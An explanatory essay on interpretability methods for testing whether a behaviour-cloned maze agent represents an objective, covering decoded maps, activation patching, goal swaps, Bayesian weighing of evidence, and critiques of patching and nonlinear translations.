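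Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. They found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. For example, a step to the left that looks like a mistake can be sensible if the map puts the goal one column too far left. A purely behavioural score would count all the mistakes against the hypothesis that the model was trying to reach the goal, but a tester with the decoded map can attribute many of them to poor information.

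However, the moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map, at about 87% on average. Of the moves that did not fit the map, 61% to 87% were still right in the real grid, depending on grid size. The model must therefore have used information that the probe missed. In the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, the map accounted for only 37.4% of those mistakes. The maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did when several possible goal positions were allowed, but this is partly because allowing more positions makes more moves count as sensible.

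### The missing causal link

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses its map by patching activations between pairs of 7 by 7 grids. The grids in each pair differed in where the goal or the model was, so no move was best in both. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs where the same move was best in both grids, patching never changed the move.

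Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid to read. Replacing them all at the last token replaces much of the computation that produces the answer. So the successful patches show that the model's move depends on the grid, which nobody doubted, but they don't show that it depends on the map the probes decoded. The failed patches don't show that the map is unused either, because the model may hold the same information in several layers. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open problem.

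The study also does not test whether a system can acquire an objective by imitation. The prompt included an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so the model could read its objective before every move. An imitator of the cheese-seeking planner gets no such instruction, so it must have acquired any objective it has in training. But comparing moves with a decoded map does not depend on the prompt, so a tester could use the same method on an imitator.

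### How much each result should count

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks an imitator mouse is equally likely to represent its demonstrator's objective or to have only a general policy. The tester runs several behavioural tests and then a goal swap, which patches in activations from runs where the demonstrator was seeking nuts instead of cheese. The swap works if the mouse then heads for the nuts in mazes outside its training data.

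| Result | Probability if it represents the objective | Probability if it has only a general policy | Tester's belief that it represents the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | – | 0.50 |
| It passes the behavioural battery | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| The goal swap also works | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The tester starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities for each result:

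(0.95 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.10) ≈ 8.4.

Odds of 8.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 8.4 / 9.4, or about 0.89. Passing the battery barely changes the odds because the imitator is likely to pass under either hypothesis. If the swap failed, the odds would be (0.95 / 0.90) × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 0.23, and the probability would fall to 0.19.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, passing the battery does not change how likely the swap is to work. This is doubtful because a general policy that copes with difficult mazes may well keep its target in one place, as the arrow-passing program does, and such a policy is easy to redirect. If the swap works in 30% of the general policies that pass the battery, instead of 10%, the final probability is 0.74.

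Repeating the swap in more mazes raises the same problem, because if a policy without an objective responds to the patch in one maze, it will probably respond in the next. Treating ten successes as independent would give unjustified odds of more than a billion to one.

The battery is still necessary, because redirecting a mouse shows little if the mouse can't find food. The battery would also provide stronger evidence if it included a behavioural dissociation. If an imitator passes the dissociation 80% of the time when it has the objective and 40% when it doesn't, passing both the battery and the swap would give a 0.94 probability that it has the objective.

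### A joint experiment

Running both kinds of test on an imitator requires a demonstrator whose objective varies. Suppose a planner moves through walled mazes that each contain one piece of cheese and one pile of nuts. Its objective assigns 30 points to the cheese and 24 to the nuts when a lamp is on, and the reverse when the lamp is off. The planner loses one point per step and heads for whichever food leaves it with more points. The imitator learns by behavioural cloning from the mazes, the lamp and the planner's moves, and never receives the points.

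In the training mazes, the less valued food is always one to three steps away, and the tester leaves out ties. If the lamp is on and the nuts are three steps away, they are worth 21 points after the walk, so the planner chooses the cheese when it is fewer than nine steps away. An imitator could match nearly all the planner's choices with a fixed-distance rule, by going to the preferred food if it is fewer than eight steps away and to the other food if it isn't. In training, this rule differs from the planner only when the preferred food is eight steps away and the other is three.

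The tester then uses new mazes with the cheese 12 steps away and the nuts 9.

| Test | Imitator that compares totals | Imitator with the fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Cheese (18 against 15) | Nuts |
| Lamp on, with activations patched from a lamp-off run | Nuts (21 against 12) | Cheese |
| Activations halfway between lamp on and lamp off | Nuts, because they are nearer | No clear prediction |

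The first test is a behavioural dissociation and the second is a goal swap. In the third, both foods should be worth 27 points, so the mouse should go to the nearer one, including in mazes where the cheese is nearer. A failure on the third test would be weak evidence, because activations halfway between two states need not encode values halfway between those of the two states.

If the mouse makes a wrong move, the tester can decode its map, as Arghal and colleagues did, and check whether the move would have been correct on that map. This reduces the risk of mistaking an inaccurate map for the lack of an objective.

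Before patching anything, the tester should write down the predictions, the layers, the mazes and the standard for success. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that findings about a network's internal circuits do not hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. A tester who tries many layers and reports the best one could therefore find a successful swap by chance. The tester should use one set of mazes to choose the layer and a different set to test it.

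The experiment also needs control networks with known mechanisms. One group would have a final stage that computes a total for each food and picks the food with the higher total. A second would be designed to allow only a fixed-distance rule, and a third would have random weights. Whoever runs the tests should not know which network is which. If the swap works in 16 of 20 networks from the first group and 2 of 20 from the second, those results give some basis for the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. These rates apply only to mechanisms that someone thought to build, and a trained imitator may use a different one.

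One such mechanism would pass all three tests. It subtracts the distance to the nuts from the distance to the cheese and sends the mouse to the cheese if the difference is below six with the lamp on, or below minus six with it off. Halfway between on and off, the limit would be zero, and the mouse would go to the nearer food. This network never computes a total for either food, but it weighs the same distances and values. Adding more foods would make the two mechanisms easier to tell apart. With ten foods, a network that stores values needs ten numbers for each lamp state, while one that stores a limit for every pair needs 45.

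### Many explanations of one network

Internal evidence also has an underdetermination problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation of a certain kind. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

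They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that produce the right outputs by themselves, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations such as AND and OR. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network whose responses to interventions matched each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

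The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is a reason to train the imitator on a demonstrator with several objectives, although results from networks this small are weak evidence about large ones.

Similar problems occur in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several valid circuits for the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer but less so when it was confident. A tester should therefore focus on mazes where the imitator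 strongly prefers one move.

If all 45,000 explanations of a network included a comparison of outcomes, their other differences would not matter for deciding whether it has an objective. But when one explanation includes a comparison and another, equally well supported, does not, the tester has to look for an intervention that would have different results under the two explanations.

### Patches that open an unused route

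A patch can change behaviour in the expected way without acting on the mechanism that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*),  output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a fixed combination of units, instead of whole units. Suppose they run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch would have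 the same effect if the first two units stored the input, although the network normally uses only the third.

A goal swap could mislead a tester in the same way. The mouse might turn towards the nuts because the patch activated a route from the lamp to its moves that the network never uses when it runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something away, and it had to name the recipient, Mary. In one layer, patching a single direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer did not reduce it. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5%. They also patched a direction in the model's main channel between layers. That patch kept most of its effect after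 the same correction, so they accepted that direction as genuine.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the correction can also reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit gives the right output of 5, but after the correction the output is 1.8. They add that the patch in GPT-2 Small changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say researchers should fit directions to many examples and test them on others.

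They are right about the correction, so a tester should not rely on it alone. But their wider view, that these effects are simply facts about how networks represent information, doesn't remove the problem for imitators. Méloux and colleagues note that part of the reply is that the method is useful, because researchers can still use it to predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to redirect the mouse, but someone who asks whether the imitator has an objective needs to know what it does when nobody is patching it.

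In the joint experiment, the tester should also check whether the patched activations resemble those from ordinary lamp-on and lamp-off runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common intervention methods often produce activations outside the normal range, even when the behaviour changes as intended. The halfway test is especially vulnerable to this problem because it deliberately creates a state that training never produced.

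### Translations that do the work

Researchers can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They learn a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the translation, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output.

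With these assumptions, a translation can extract the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then choose activations that produce the required output. A tester could therefore appear to find the scoring program's distances in a network that only passes arrows. Anderson's rival theories of mental imagery also relied on a translation with no limit on its complexity.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. On a task like the one with Mary and John, they matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only after training, and their success followed the model's own performance more closely. But restricting the translation to linear ones is not a complete solution, because an objective might have a nonlinear encoding, as the map in GPT-OSS-20B apparently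 does. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that some linear translations can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for.

Testing the translation in new situations is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names that had not appeared in its training data, it failed. Their other translations did work on new examples of a familiar kind, so the test mazes must differ substantially from those used to fit the translation, with longer routes and different arrangements of walls. The control networks with random weights should also fail the test. If a goal swap works on them, its success comes from the translation rather than from anything the network has learned.

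Patching all the activations in a layer requires no learned translations or directions. But it is less precise, and the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B show that it can fail when the same information is present in many layers.

### Weights and activations

Rajcic and Søgaard failed to read goals from the weights of up to 1,000 small networks, but this is weak evidence about the kind of objective that matters for an imitator. The "goal" in their experiment was only which of two sets of points a network had learned to sort, and the networks took no actions and had no outcomes to rank.

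Failure with weights also doesn't imply failure with activations. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes its list of weights but not its behaviour. Ten hidden units in one layer have more than 3.6 million possible orders. A classifier that compares the weights of many networks has to learn to ignore such differences, but a probe trained on the activations of a single network doesn't, because the units stay in the same order for every input. The tester can also label the activations, because they know from the lamp which objective the demonstrator had in each run.

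Mechanisms can differ between networks, so the tester should still expect to train new probes and locate the relevant activations again for each network, including the controls.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), which found brain activity that tracks an animal's progress towards a goal. They infer that an agent may reach a goal without representing it. Something similar could be true of an imitator, so a probe for "cheese" or "nuts" might find nothing. A probe for progress would be worth trying. Arghal and colleagues read the distance to the goal from GPT-OSS-20B's activations with an average error of about three steps. Such a signal would amount to a representation of the objective if the network compared its possible moves by the progress each would bring, as the scoring program compares them by distance.
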